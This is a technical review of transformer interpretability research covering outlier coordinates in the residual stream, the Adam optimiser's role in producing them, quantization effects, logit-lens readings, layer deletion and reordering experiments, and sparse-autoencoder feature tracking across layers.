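Large models reliably keep very large numbers in a handful of residual stream coordinates. This is unexpected because a model could use any set of axes equally well, so no single coordinate should stand out. Research into the cause has pointed mainly to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the weights of most language models during training. The same research produced a model whose blocks all compute in unrelated coordinates and perform as well as an ordinary model's, which helps to clarify what a shared basis requires.

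### Six coordinates that ruin 8-bit arithmetic

If the axes are arbitrary, anything a block writes should be spread across all the coordinates. A vector of length 100 in a random direction among 1,280 coordinates has entries of typical size 100/√1280, or about 2.8. A single coordinate with a value of 100 in text after text would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

*BERT Busters* (2021) had already reported a few such coordinates in BERT and related models, and in GPT-2. Disabling them in BERT changed less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters but seriously disrupted it. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) ran into the same problem while compressing larger models by rounding numbers to 8-bit integers, from −127 to 127. The simplest scheme scales a set of numbers so that the largest becomes 127. If most of the numbers lie between −1 and 1 but one is 20, each integer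 step is worth about 0.16, and the ordinary numbers fall on only 13 of the 255 levels. With 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, they would all round to zero.

As models grew, a few coordinates began to hold values up to 20 times larger than those in the others, first in about a quarter of the layers and, by 6.7 billion parameters, in every layer. At that size, a single sequence of text produced about 150,000 of these outliers, all in the same six coordinates. Setting those six to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing six random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

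### Kurtosis as a test for special axes

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage and colleagues, 2023) examined why these outliers line up with the axes, rather than what they represent. It studied a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a test batch of 131,072 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates whose absolute value exceeded 6 at least once. Dettmers and colleagues also required large values to recur in a quarter of the layers and 6% of the positions, so their much smaller count is not comparable.

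A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, which is sensitive to rare extreme values. For the entries x_i of one stream vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (x_i − μ)⁴ / (average of (x_i − μ)²)²

If each feature points in a random direction, the entries of the stream vector should have a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a normal distribution. The standard way to generate a random direction is to draw every coordinate from a normal distribution and rescale the vector, so each such feature contributes normally distributed entries. Sums of normal variables are also normal, so the stream vector's entries should be normally distributed too.

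A single outlier can greatly increase kurtosis. A vector with 1,279 normally distributed entries of typical size 1 and one entry of 20 has a kurtosis of about 74. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, but when the researchers applied a fixed random rotation to the same vectors, it fell almost exactly to 3. A high value shows that the axes are special, but special axes could still give a value of 3 if the features were normally distributed.

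### Normalisation and rounding errors

LayerNorm depends on the choice of axes because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and applies a separate gain to each one. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned gain for the whole vector and works the same way however the axes are rotated. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme. Outliers can therefore arise without either feature of LayerNorm, although normalisation could still contribute to them by dividing by the vector's size.

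Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding errors as another cause. Computers store a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's precision. A model might gain by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model, which mixes these features, hardly changed its loss, so the separation brings no benefit when the model runs. Rounding errors in the gradients could still favour certain axes during training.

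To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the blocks and the stream. The shared-rotation model used one rotation for every read and its inverse for every write. The independent-rotations model used a different rotation for each read and each write. If P_ℓ and Q_ℓ are the rotations before and after a block, and we treat the block as having one read and one write, the update is

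h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + Q_ℓ F_ℓ(P_ℓ h_ℓ)

Both models' losses differed slightly from the ordinary model's early in training, then matched it. If keeping large and small numbers in separate coordinates helped with precision, using unrelated axes in every block should have raised the loss.

The location of the outliers was stronger evidence. The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in both models. In the shared-rotation model, however, the rotated vectors entering the feed-forward networks had tails as heavy as the ordinary model's. The outliers lined up with the axes of the weights, even though the blocks' outputs were added in the stream's axes. In the independent-rotations model, the vectors entering the blocks had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in the early layers. Evidently, one block can produce slightly heavy tails by itself, but large outliers require many blocks that use the same axes.

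### One sum, many coordinate systems

In the independent-rotations model, coordinate 12 of one block's input is unrelated to coordinate 12 of the next block's. The network performs equally well because the rotations affect only the route through each block. The skip path still carries h_ℓ forward unchanged, and every block's output is still added to the same sum. Block 20 can therefore read what block 2 wrote along the same direction in the stream. Block 20's effective input matrix is W_I P_20, and training adjusts W_I to suit the fixed rotation.

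This answers more exactly Chris Krapu's question about why "dog" should stay at dimension 12. The blocks only need to use the same direction in the stream for "dog", after accounting for any rotations between them. "Dog" doesn't need its own dimension, and the blocks don't need to number their inputs in the same way.

Elhage and colleagues report no logit-lens readings of this model, but its design gives no reason to expect the lens to fail. The part of the gradient that comes directly from W_U still reaches every block's output. It then passes through Q_ℓ before reaching the block's weights, so each block can still learn to write along directions that W_U reads.

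### Why suspicion fell on Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). It changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, with the usual correction for the averages' starting values, the fraction is 1 or −1 for nearly every weight, so they all move by the same amount.

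Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights opposite the gradient, along (−3, −1), while Adam moves them along (−1, −1). If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0), and Adam now moves the weights opposite the gradient too. Adam's path, unlike SGD's, therefore depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

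Each coordinate of the stream corresponds to one column in every block's input matrix and one row in every output matrix, so Adam favours the same axes throughout an ordinary model. Independent rotations break this alignment, which is consistent with the weak outliers in the model that uses them. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely remaining cause but did not claim to have proved it.

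### Training with other optimisers

Replacing Adam with SGD is a more direct test. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD reached the same loss as Adam but needed about 16 times as many steps. *S2D* (2026) cites this contrast, along with the rotation experiments, as evidence that the outliers' extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimisation.

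In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They then built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. They also added 1 to the denominator of the attention softmax, which lets all of a head's attention weights be small. In the ordinary softmax the weights must add up to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to tends to put its weight on the first token.

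| Optimiser | Softmax in attention | Gain in normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | single | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | modified | single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | single | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | one per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam, so the SGD model didn't avoid outliers by learning less. But the last two rows show that changing the optimiser is not always enough to remove them. With the ordinary softmax, the remaining outliers are mostly at the first token, where kurtosis averaged 446 in longer runs with OrthoAdam, compared with 20 elsewhere.

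A separate gain for each coordinate also brought the outliers back. Elhage and colleagues had removed those gains and still found outliers, but they were training with Adam. If either the gains or Adam can produce outliers alone, removing only one will leave the outliers in place and make it seem that the one removed doesn't cause them.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, attribute extreme outliers to the combination of pre-norm blocks and optimisers that scale each weight separately. Changing either the blocks or the optimiser removed most of the outliers. SOAP is an optimiser that runs Adam in rotated axes, continually updated from the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter pre-norm model, SOAP lowered their measure of kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1, from 61.4 to 5.1, and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80.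 In a 7-billion-parameter model, they kept Adam but replaced the normalisation in the blocks with other stabilising measures. Kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with more than 600 in the pre-norm version.

*ARO* shows that SOAP and Muon, another recent optimiser, can both be written in roughly the same form as OrthoAdam: rotate the gradient, apply a simple rule, and rotate the result back. According to *MALT* (2026), expressing the gradient in other axes first does not change the direction of Muon's step. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues used Muon to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. They also switched to a single normalisation gain and added a learned matrix to the embedding, so *Survey of Optimizers*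 (2026) notes that it is still unclear how much of the effect came from the optimiser. Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that the single gain mattered too.

An optimiser that isn't tied to fixed axes can still produce large outliers. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, compared six optimisers by the ratio of the largest entry to the median one at the end of the network. Muon had the lowest ratio, and Shampoo, from which SOAP takes its rotated axes, had the highest. Bobby He and colleagues had found that a close relative of Shampoo reduced outliers. The two groups used different architectures and measures, which may explain the disagreement.

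### Rotation before rounding

Engineers can also reduce outliers after training by rotating the coordinates. QuaRot applies random rotations to a trained model before rounding its numbers, and SpinQuant learns the rotations. Both methods work because a rotation applied consistently leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But a rotation that spreads a value of 1,000 evenly over 10,000 coordinates still adds 10 to each. Values this large occur mainly inside the feed-forward networks, and *SmoothRot* (2025) handles them by rescaling individual coordinates as well as rotating.

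Smaller outliers don't always make a model easier to compress. Vlassis and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to the same loss with different optimisers, then rounded their weights and inputs to 4 bits. The Shampoo model kept an average accuracy of 63.88%, while the Muon model fell to 47.75%. Errors build up from layer to layer, which a measure of outliers at one layer doesn't capture.

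### Why the numbers are so large

Adam helps explain why outliers lie on the axes, but the rotation experiments are weaker evidence about why the values are so large. Rotating an ordinary model's vectors lowers their kurtosis to 3 without changing their lengths, so kurtosis can't detect a large direction that lies between the axes. The shared-rotation model still had its large directions, but they no longer lay on the stream's axes. *S2D* infers from the rotation experiments that models don't need the extreme magnitudes, but the experiments don't establish this.

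Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that the large values do have a use, because under RMSNorm raising one coordinate makes all the others smaller. They found fixed outlier coordinates in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, three recent families of open models. The outlier itself need not contribute much. In one of their models, the normalisation gain on the outlier, coordinate 304, fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed near 1.

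On this account, the outlier coordinate carries little content and mainly sets the scale of the other coordinates after normalisation. That would help to explain why zeroing six coordinates did so much damage in Dettmers and colleagues' models, since the change would also enlarge all the others. It may also explain why giving each coordinate its own gain encourages outliers, since a gain can shrink a large value without affecting the rest only if that value lies on a single axis.

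Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by training 2-billion-parameter models. Capping the stream's values at 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. When they replaced normalisation with a function that treats each coordinate separately, the largest value fell from 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose by about 0.25. They then added learned gates after each normalisation, which gave the model another way to rescale its vectors. In a model that already had gated attention, these gates reduced the largest value from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006.

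Models therefore seem to need some way to rescale, though not necessarily these outliers. *TWEO*, a training method that adds a loss term to penalise extreme values, reduced the largest values from more than 10,000 to less than 20 with comparable performance. Unlike a hard cap, which blocks the arrangement a model already uses, a penalty during training allows the model to learn another.

### Directions tied to the prediction

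Some directions might be special because of their content, whatever axes the model uses. In an exploratory forum post from 2026, Guda examines the rest of the stream relative to the row of W_U for the token that the model predicts. In the models tested, this row was 84° to 87° from the directions in which the stream varied most between prompts. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular, so the angles that Guda finds striking are, if anything, slightly smaller than chance would suggest.

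About 70% of the way through the network, Guda also set aside the predicted token's direction and scrambled the directions with the most remaining variation. The generated text departed from the original after about one token on average, compared with 23 tokens when Guda scrambled a random 12-dimensional subspace. But scrambling high-variance directions changes the stream more than scrambling random ones, so the comparison doesn't establish that the high-variance directions matter because of their relation to the prediction.

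### What large coordinates do to an early reading

As the toy example with a third coordinate showed, an outlier can affect the logit lens through normalisation even if W_U ignores it. At the scale of a real stream, with 1,279 ordinary entries of typical size 1, one outlier of 100 raises the root mean square from 1 to about 3, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries to a third of the size they would otherwise have. If the final gain for the outlier is close to zero, the tokens keep their order, but a lead of 6 logits becomes a lead of 2, and the odds between the top two tokens fall from about 400 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Token ranks are therefore safer to compare across layers than probabilities or KL divergences, provided that W_U ignores the outlier.

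Early layers are especially prone to this problem. Bobby He and colleagues rarely found the most extreme outliers in the last layers, whose vectors the final normalisation was trained to handle. In their 1.2-billion-parameter model, the worst outliers were in layer 2. The first token is a particularly bad position to read. In Kaul and colleagues' standard 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest value averaged about 57,000 there, compared with about 7,000 at other positions.

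Outliers also distort cosine similarity, a common way to compare stream vectors. Two vectors with unrelated ordinary entries have a cosine close to 0, but an outlier of 100 in the same coordinate of both raises it to 0.89. If two vectors have identical ordinary entries and only one has the outlier, their cosine is 0.34, although 1,279 of the 1,280 coordinates agree.

Trained models show the first of these effects. Ferrando and colleagues describe a tendency for the vectors of randomly chosen tokens to point in similar directions. In the layer where Bobby He and colleagues found a kurtosis above 1,000, the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8. They connect the kurtosis to the similarity through an identity. If X is a matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate, the squared entries of XXᵀ, which compares tokens, have the same sum as those of XᵀX, which compares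 coordinates. When the tokens' vectors are very similar, this sum is large, so either a few coordinates hold very large values or many coordinates vary together.

Subtracting each layer's average vector before comparing removes an outlier only if it is the same for every token. Dropping the largest coordinates doesn't help if the large direction doesn't line up with a coordinate axis.

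## How much the stream changes between layers, 2023 to 2026

A high similarity between the stream vectors of two layers is weak evidence that the layers encode information in the same way, since one large coordinate or a shared constant can produce it. Researchers can test this more directly by measuring what each block adds, by deleting or reordering whole blocks, or by following single features through the network. In the models tested, the middle layers read and write compatible directions, but later blocks often outweigh the content along those directions and may remove it.

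### Small steps

In the gradient test by Belrose and colleagues, the block outputs of Pythia 6.9B pointed slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Even at the largest cosine they found, 0.05, only 0.25% of an output's squared length lies along the gradient. The other 99.75% may serve later blocks or later tokens, but the test can't show which coordinates that part uses.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a single matrix can predict the stream after a block from the stream before it. They collected many tokens' vectors at two neighbouring layers, subtracted each layer's average, and scaled each collection to an overall size of 1. With X and Y for the two results, one row per token, their score is

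linearity = 1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

where A can be any matrix. In every model they tested, including members of the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, the score was close to 1, and they give 0.99 as the typical figure.

Much of this linearity comes from the skip path. Suppose a block's output is a tenth as long as the stream and no matrix can predict any of it. The unpredictable part is then 0.01/1.01 of the new vectors' squared length, so the linearity score is still 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the old vectors and scored the block outputs alone, linearity fell considerably.

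A high score doesn't rule out a change of coordinates either. The map A can be a rotation, so a block that turned the whole stream by 90° would score a perfect 1. The blocks' short outputs are better evidence against such a change. An output a tenth as long as the stream vector can turn it by at most about 6°, so a large change of coordinates would take many blocks.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with an added penalty to reduce the angle between neighbouring layers' vectors. With the penalty, a 650-million-parameter model's average score on language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1, and a 150-million-parameter model's rose from 41.1 to 42.8. Both models were trained on simple stories and textbooks, so the gain may not carry over to large models.

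### Growth that weakens old content

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially*, measured the length of the stream vector at each layer. In the largest GPT-2, it grew by about 4.5% per block between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold. If every block wrote a vector of the same length in a new direction, the stream's length would grow with the square root of depth, or only 2.9-fold over the same layers. Later blocks must therefore write larger vectors. Most of the other models they tested also had long stretches of exponential growth.

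The residual stream grows with depth, and each block normalises its input. A vector written at layer 5 that no later block changes therefore has only about a fifth of its original strength by layer 41, though its direction stays the same. This can make content from early layers hard to read, even in a perfectly shared basis.

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that overshadowing old content is easier than cancelling it. To cancel a vector, a block has to write its exact negative, but the block receives only a normalised copy of the stream, which doesn't show how long the original was. Writing new content slightly larger than the old avoids this problem. At the first token of a text, the vector's length followed an irregular curve instead of growing steadily, which fits this explanation. That token can't attend to anything earlier, so its vector is highly predictable and a block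 can learn the right amount to subtract. In some of EleutherAI's models, the length also fell at ordinary positions near the end of the network, which suggests that blocks can sometimes predict the scale well enough to cancel content there too.

Part of the growth comes from the weights. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random inputs of a fixed size to the feed-forward networks, the outputs still grew from layer 30 to layer 43 at the same rate as on real text. This is a rough test, because the random inputs activated about four times as many neurons as real ones.

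How far a block turns the stream vector depends on the direction of the block's output. A block can lengthen the stream by 4.5% by adding a vector 4.5% as long in the same direction, which causes no turn, or one 30% as long at right angles, which turns the stream by 17°. The outputs in the largest GPT-2 were much too short for the second case, so they must have pointed partly along the stream. Part of this alignment could come from a vector that is the same for every token and grows with depth. By contrast, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports that outputs in eight newer models were nearly perpendicular to the stream at all depths.

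The residual stream vector can turn a long way without any change of coordinates. Suppose its length grows fivefold between layers 5 and 41, purely through additions at right angles to the layer 5 vector. The cosine between the layer 5 and layer 41 vectors would then be only 0.2, an angle of 78°. But the sum would still contain the whole layer 5 vector. Before normalisation, a later block reading along that vector's direction would get the same value as an early one.

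Smooth change is equally weak evidence in the other direction. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that the values of individual coordinates were strongly continuous across layers, which they thought notable because the architecture favours no particular axes. But the skip path copies each coordinate to the same place in the next layer, so if each layer adds only a small output, the values would change smoothly along any set of axes.

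### Deleting and reordering blocks

If a block changed the stream's coordinates, deleting it would leave all later blocks reading the wrong directions. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia models with a million tokens of text. They deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy.

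The exceptions were at the first and last layers. Removing the first layer or swapping the first two made the models spread their probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same to the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which agrees with Belrose and colleagues' finding that only the first of Pythia 6.9B's 32 blocks was crucial.

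Swaps are more informative than deletions, as they were in Veit and colleagues' image networks. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less damage than deleting one. The layer moved earlier still contributed something useful without the output of the layer it normally follows, which it could do only if the directions it read and wrote still suited its new position.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested this over greater distances with larger rearrangements of the middle layers of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They did not change Llama's weights, but the standard BERT tests include some fine-tuning. The table ranks the changes by average performance over several benchmarks.

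| Change to a run of middle layers | Rank |
|---|---|
| Run them all on the same input, average the results, and feed the average back in twice more | 1 (least harmful) |
| Run them in random order | 2 |
| Run them in reverse order | 3 |
| Run them all on the same input once and average the results | 4 |
| Skip them | 5 |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | 6 (most harmful) |

Performance fell gradually as more layers were affected, except when copies of the centre layer replaced the others, in which case it soon dropped to the level of guessing. Running layers in random or reverse order worked better than skipping them, so layers still helped when they ran many places away from their usual position. If the layers used unrelated coordinates, moving them would have added noise, and skipping them should have worked better.

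These results show that the middle layers don't use unrelated coordinates, but they don't rule out slow drift. If the basis rotated steadily by 90° over 32 blocks, a block moved ten places would be off by only 28°, and 88% of a vector's length would still lie along the direction the block reads. Such a drift might cause a gradual loss of performance, but we might also see this loss in a fixed basis, because some blocks need results that other blocks compute first.

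Results on GSM8K, the mathematical benchmark in the set, support the second reason. Most changes hurt performance on it more than on the other benchmarks, and it was the only one where performance did not degrade gracefully when the middle layers ran in parallel. In one example, the altered Llama2-7B set up the right calculation for the cost of three pairs of shorts but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. A general mismatch of coordinates would not obviously cause an arithmetic error while leaving the set-up correct.

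The failure of the repeated centre layer shows that a common basis doesn't make blocks interchangeable. All the copies read and write the same directions, but they keep making similar additions, and Sun and colleagues found that the vectors moved steadily apart. Jastrzębski and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they repeated a block in an image network.

Tolerance for these changes varies between models. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less tolerant, especially of changes in order. Lad and colleagues also found Pythia less robust than GPT-2. They suggest that GPT-2 is more robust because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and because it has fewer parameters in each layer. Both explanations concern redundancy rather than coordinates, so these tests don't directly measure how well a model's layers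 share a basis.

### Following features from layer to layer

To follow particular content, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each stream vector as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list:

h ≈ b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + …

Each d_i is a fixed direction, called a feature, and b is a constant. The activation a_i is the amount of that feature in h and is zero for most features at any one token. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

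Researchers usually train one autoencoder per layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead trained a single autoencoder on the vectors from all layers of each model, using mostly Pythia models, so that each feature had the same direction at every layer. Because the skip path carries forward whatever a block writes, they expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

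Over 10 million tokens, many features were active at several layers, but for a single token, a feature was often active at only one. Lawson and colleagues found that the variance of each feature's activity across layers was about a hundred times greater over all tokens than for a single token. The same direction is therefore used at different layers in different texts, as a shared basis would allow, but at a given token it seldom stays active across many layers.

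The method may understate how long content lasts. The autoencoder scales all vectors to the same size and then keeps only the 32 strongest features of each. As the stream grows, a feature that a block writes once would lose relative strength, and at some layer it would drop out of the top 32 even though its content was still in the stream.

Drift could also make features inactive by moving content away from their fixed directions. To test this, Lawson and colleagues passed the vectors of three Pythia models through the tuned lens's translators before encoding them. This didn't clearly make features active at more layers, so drift is probably not the main reason they become inactive. It may still explain some cases, because the translators correct drift only where doing so helps predict the next token. In larger models, features were active at more layers. Neighbouring layers' vectors were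 also more alike, even after Lawson and colleagues subtracted each layer's average.

A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation but a separate vector for every layer, so the feature's direction can differ between layers. We can compare the vectors to see whether it does.

Another approach is to train an autoencoder for each layer and then match the features between layers. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did this for Gemma 2, an open Google model. They rescaled the autoencoders' weights to allow for the growth of the stream, then found the one-to-one pairing of features that made the weights agree best for each pair of neighbouring layers. They used a separate language model to check, from short descriptions, whether the paired features meant the same thing.

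This comes close to testing the shared-basis claim as defined, because it checks whether nearly equal directions have the same meaning. In the first layers, almost no pairs did. The share began to rise after layer 10, and between layers 19 and 20 the pairs with the closest weights had similar meanings. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the early mismatch on the autoencoders, because the number of features active at once varies widely between autoencoders in those layers. Features there may also mix several meanings, which would make their descriptions unreliable.

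Match rates can be very low in other transformers. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines models trained on gene activity instead of text. In the 18-layer model, 2% to 3% of the features at any layer matched a feature at the next layer, and 98.2% of the first layer's features appeared in no more than three layers.

A close match between directions with the same meaning is good evidence that two layers share that direction, because unrelated directions in hundreds or thousands of dimensions are almost never close. A failed match is harder to interpret, because the two autoencoders may only have divided the same content differently. This can happen even when both are trained on the same layer, so the match rate in that case would be a useful baseline. The language-model results therefore support a shared basis for some features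 in the later layers of Gemma 2, but they don't settle whether the same is true of its early layers.

### Content that later blocks remove

A later block can remove content as well as outweigh it. This causes trouble for direct logit attribution, the practice of multiplying a block's output by W_U and treating the result as the block's contribution to the prediction. In the toy model with rows (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", suppose that three blocks write to an empty stream:

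| Block | What it does | Output | Stream afterwards | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leaves a message for block 5 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | cat |
| 5 | Reads the message and promotes "dog" | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | cat |
| 10 | Reads the message and removes it | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | dog |

Attribution gives block 2 a score of +2 for "cat" and block 10 a score of −2. Both scores are correct as terms in the final sum, but they cancel and don't show how block 2 affects the outcome. If we delete block 2, the other two blocks have nothing to read and write nothing, so the final vector changes from (0, 1) to (0, 0). Block 2's effect was therefore to add 1 to the score for "dog". The logit lens is also misleading here because it appears to show the model changing its prediction from "cat" to "dog".

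Removing a block can also make a network seem to repair itself. Without block 5, deleting block 2 would leave the final prediction unchanged, because block 10 would stop subtracting. A researcher who saw a large attribution for block 2 but no effect from deleting it might conclude that another block had taken over its function.

There is some indirect evidence that trained models remove content from the stream. Elhage and colleagues had reported only hints of this. Lad and colleagues looked for "suppression" neurons, which sharply lower the scores of a small group of tokens. They decoded each neuron's output vector with W_U and picked out the neurons whose token scores had a few extreme values, mostly negative. These neurons became more common with depth, and in the last few layers they outnumbered neurons that promote tokens.

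Lad and colleagues suggest that these neurons may delete features that the model no longer needs. But a neuron that lowers the score of "cat" could instead be adding new information, for example that the sentence needs a verb. To show removal, we would need to know that the neuron responds to an earlier block's output and subtracts that same content, which we can't tell from the output weights alone.

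Layers can share a basis whether content persists or is removed. Content persists if no later block writes along its direction. To remove it, a later block must write along the same direction with the opposite sign, so the direction must represent the same content in both blocks. The layers stop sharing a basis only if a block moves the content to a new direction, or if later blocks use the old direction to represent something else.

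### Stages across depth

Several groups have divided the network's depth into stages because the results at its ends differ so much from those in the middle. Lad and colleagues propose four stages. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build features from context, while the logit lens output moves only a little closer to the final prediction. From about halfway, neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and the logit lens output approaches the final distribution much faster. The last layers sharpen the result by suppressing alternatives. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and stages can overlap.

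This fits the cosine similarities that Sun and colleagues measured between layers in Llama2-13B. The layers fell into distinct groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the large middle, and the last one or two. Outliers can inflate cosine similarities, but in Llama2-7B the same divisions matched the deletion results, which don't rely on cosines. Sun and colleagues concluded that the middle layers share one space, while the beginning and the end may each use a different one.

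Lombardo and colleagues found a similar division with a different method, in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained a tuned lens for each layer and identified the directions in the stream that its matrix corrected most. They measured how closely these directions agreed between neighbouring layers. The agreement rose over the early layers, stayed roughly level through the middle, and fell towards the end, which gave them three phases.

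| Phase | Average share of depth | How often the logit lens ranks the model's final token first |
|---|---|---|
| "Seeding Multiplexing" | 20% | about 1% |
| "Hoisting Overriding" | 59% | about 3–10% |
| "Focal Convergence" | 21% | about 30–50% |

Deeper models had a longer middle phase, but their last phase had nearly the same number of layers. In the last phase, the block outputs grew up to ten times longer and lay along fewer directions, and the logit lens began to recover the final token often. Sun and colleagues had also found that Pythia models of all sizes end with only one distinct layer. Converting the stream into a form that W_U can read therefore seems to take a roughly fixed number of layers, however deep the network is.

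Lombardo and colleagues interpret the first phase as the model placing several candidate tokens in the stream in a form that W_U can't yet read. Their evidence is that the trained lens ranked the final token first at 20% of positions near the start of the phase and at 35% by the end. But a trained matrix can itself complete common word pairs such as "Barack Obama", so these early successes don't show that the model has already computed those candidates. The phases also describe the lens's corrections, which depend on both W_U and the stream. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their account with interventions.

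Other work on recent models also finds that the readout becomes useful late. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* gives models short family stories that end just before a word such as "daughter" or "grandson", then measures how much probability the logit lens assigns to words for relatives. In models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, this probability became very high about two-thirds of the way through the network. Among the model families tested, Qwen2.5 became readable latest and Phi-4 earliest. In almost all the models, the probability dipped in the final layers and the distribution spread out, so the last blocks do more than strengthen the leading answer.

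The change can be abrupt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and compared the scores of the answer labels at each layer. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a set of common-sense questions was 26%, about chance, just before layer 25. It jumped to 87% at layer 25 and was 86% at the final layer. The corresponding jump usually came at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B. Fine-tuning the Qwen and Llama models on such questions improved their answers but didn't change the layer where the jump occurred.

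Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal interpret this as the layer at which the model commits to an answer. Since they used the logit lens, the jump shows only when the answer becomes readable. The answer could be determined earlier, in directions that W_U doesn't read or at an earlier token, and a single block could then write the matching letter. One block can easily write along the directions for four labels, though it would have great difficulty rotating the whole stream. The jump was also less sharp when the labels were Roman numerals, which suggests that it depends partly on the form the answer has to take.

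The older account therefore needs some adjustment for current models. In nostalgebraist's GPT-2 example, the final top guess usually ranked near the top by the middle of the network. In Lombardo and colleagues' models, the logit lens rarely ranks the final token first before the last fifth of the network. These measures differ because a token can rank high without being first. GPT-2 also became readable late on the family stories, so the smooth convergence from the middle may have been partly due to the text and the measure.

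The division between the ends and the middle has held up better. Growth has too, since Lombardo and colleagues found that block outputs get longer with depth. This seems to conflict with a 2025 result by Csordás and colleagues, summarised in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, that blocks in the second half of a model contribute much less to the stream than those in the first half. Both can be true if the stream grows faster than the outputs over much of that half. Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping later layers affects predictions less than skipping earlier ones, which extends the deletion results. The reordering tests are the best evidence here against unrelated coordinates in the middle layers, but they were run on models released in 2023 or earlier.

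## Design choices that help or hinder the readout, 2016 to 2026

Some models can be read through W_U from halfway through their layers, but others only near the end. If the skip path makes a model readable, changing the vector that enters the path, the scaling along it, or the way it carries vectors forward should change the readout. Model designers have varied all three, but rarely to study the logit lens, so much of the evidence comes from models that also differ in other ways.

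### One matrix or two

In 2016, Press and Wolf, and separately Inan and colleagues, tied the input and output embeddings of recurrent language models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved perplexity and saved parameters, and that GPT-2 and BERT adopted it. The saving matters most in small models, because the two embedding matrices hold 73.4% of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only 9.2% in Pythia-2.8B.

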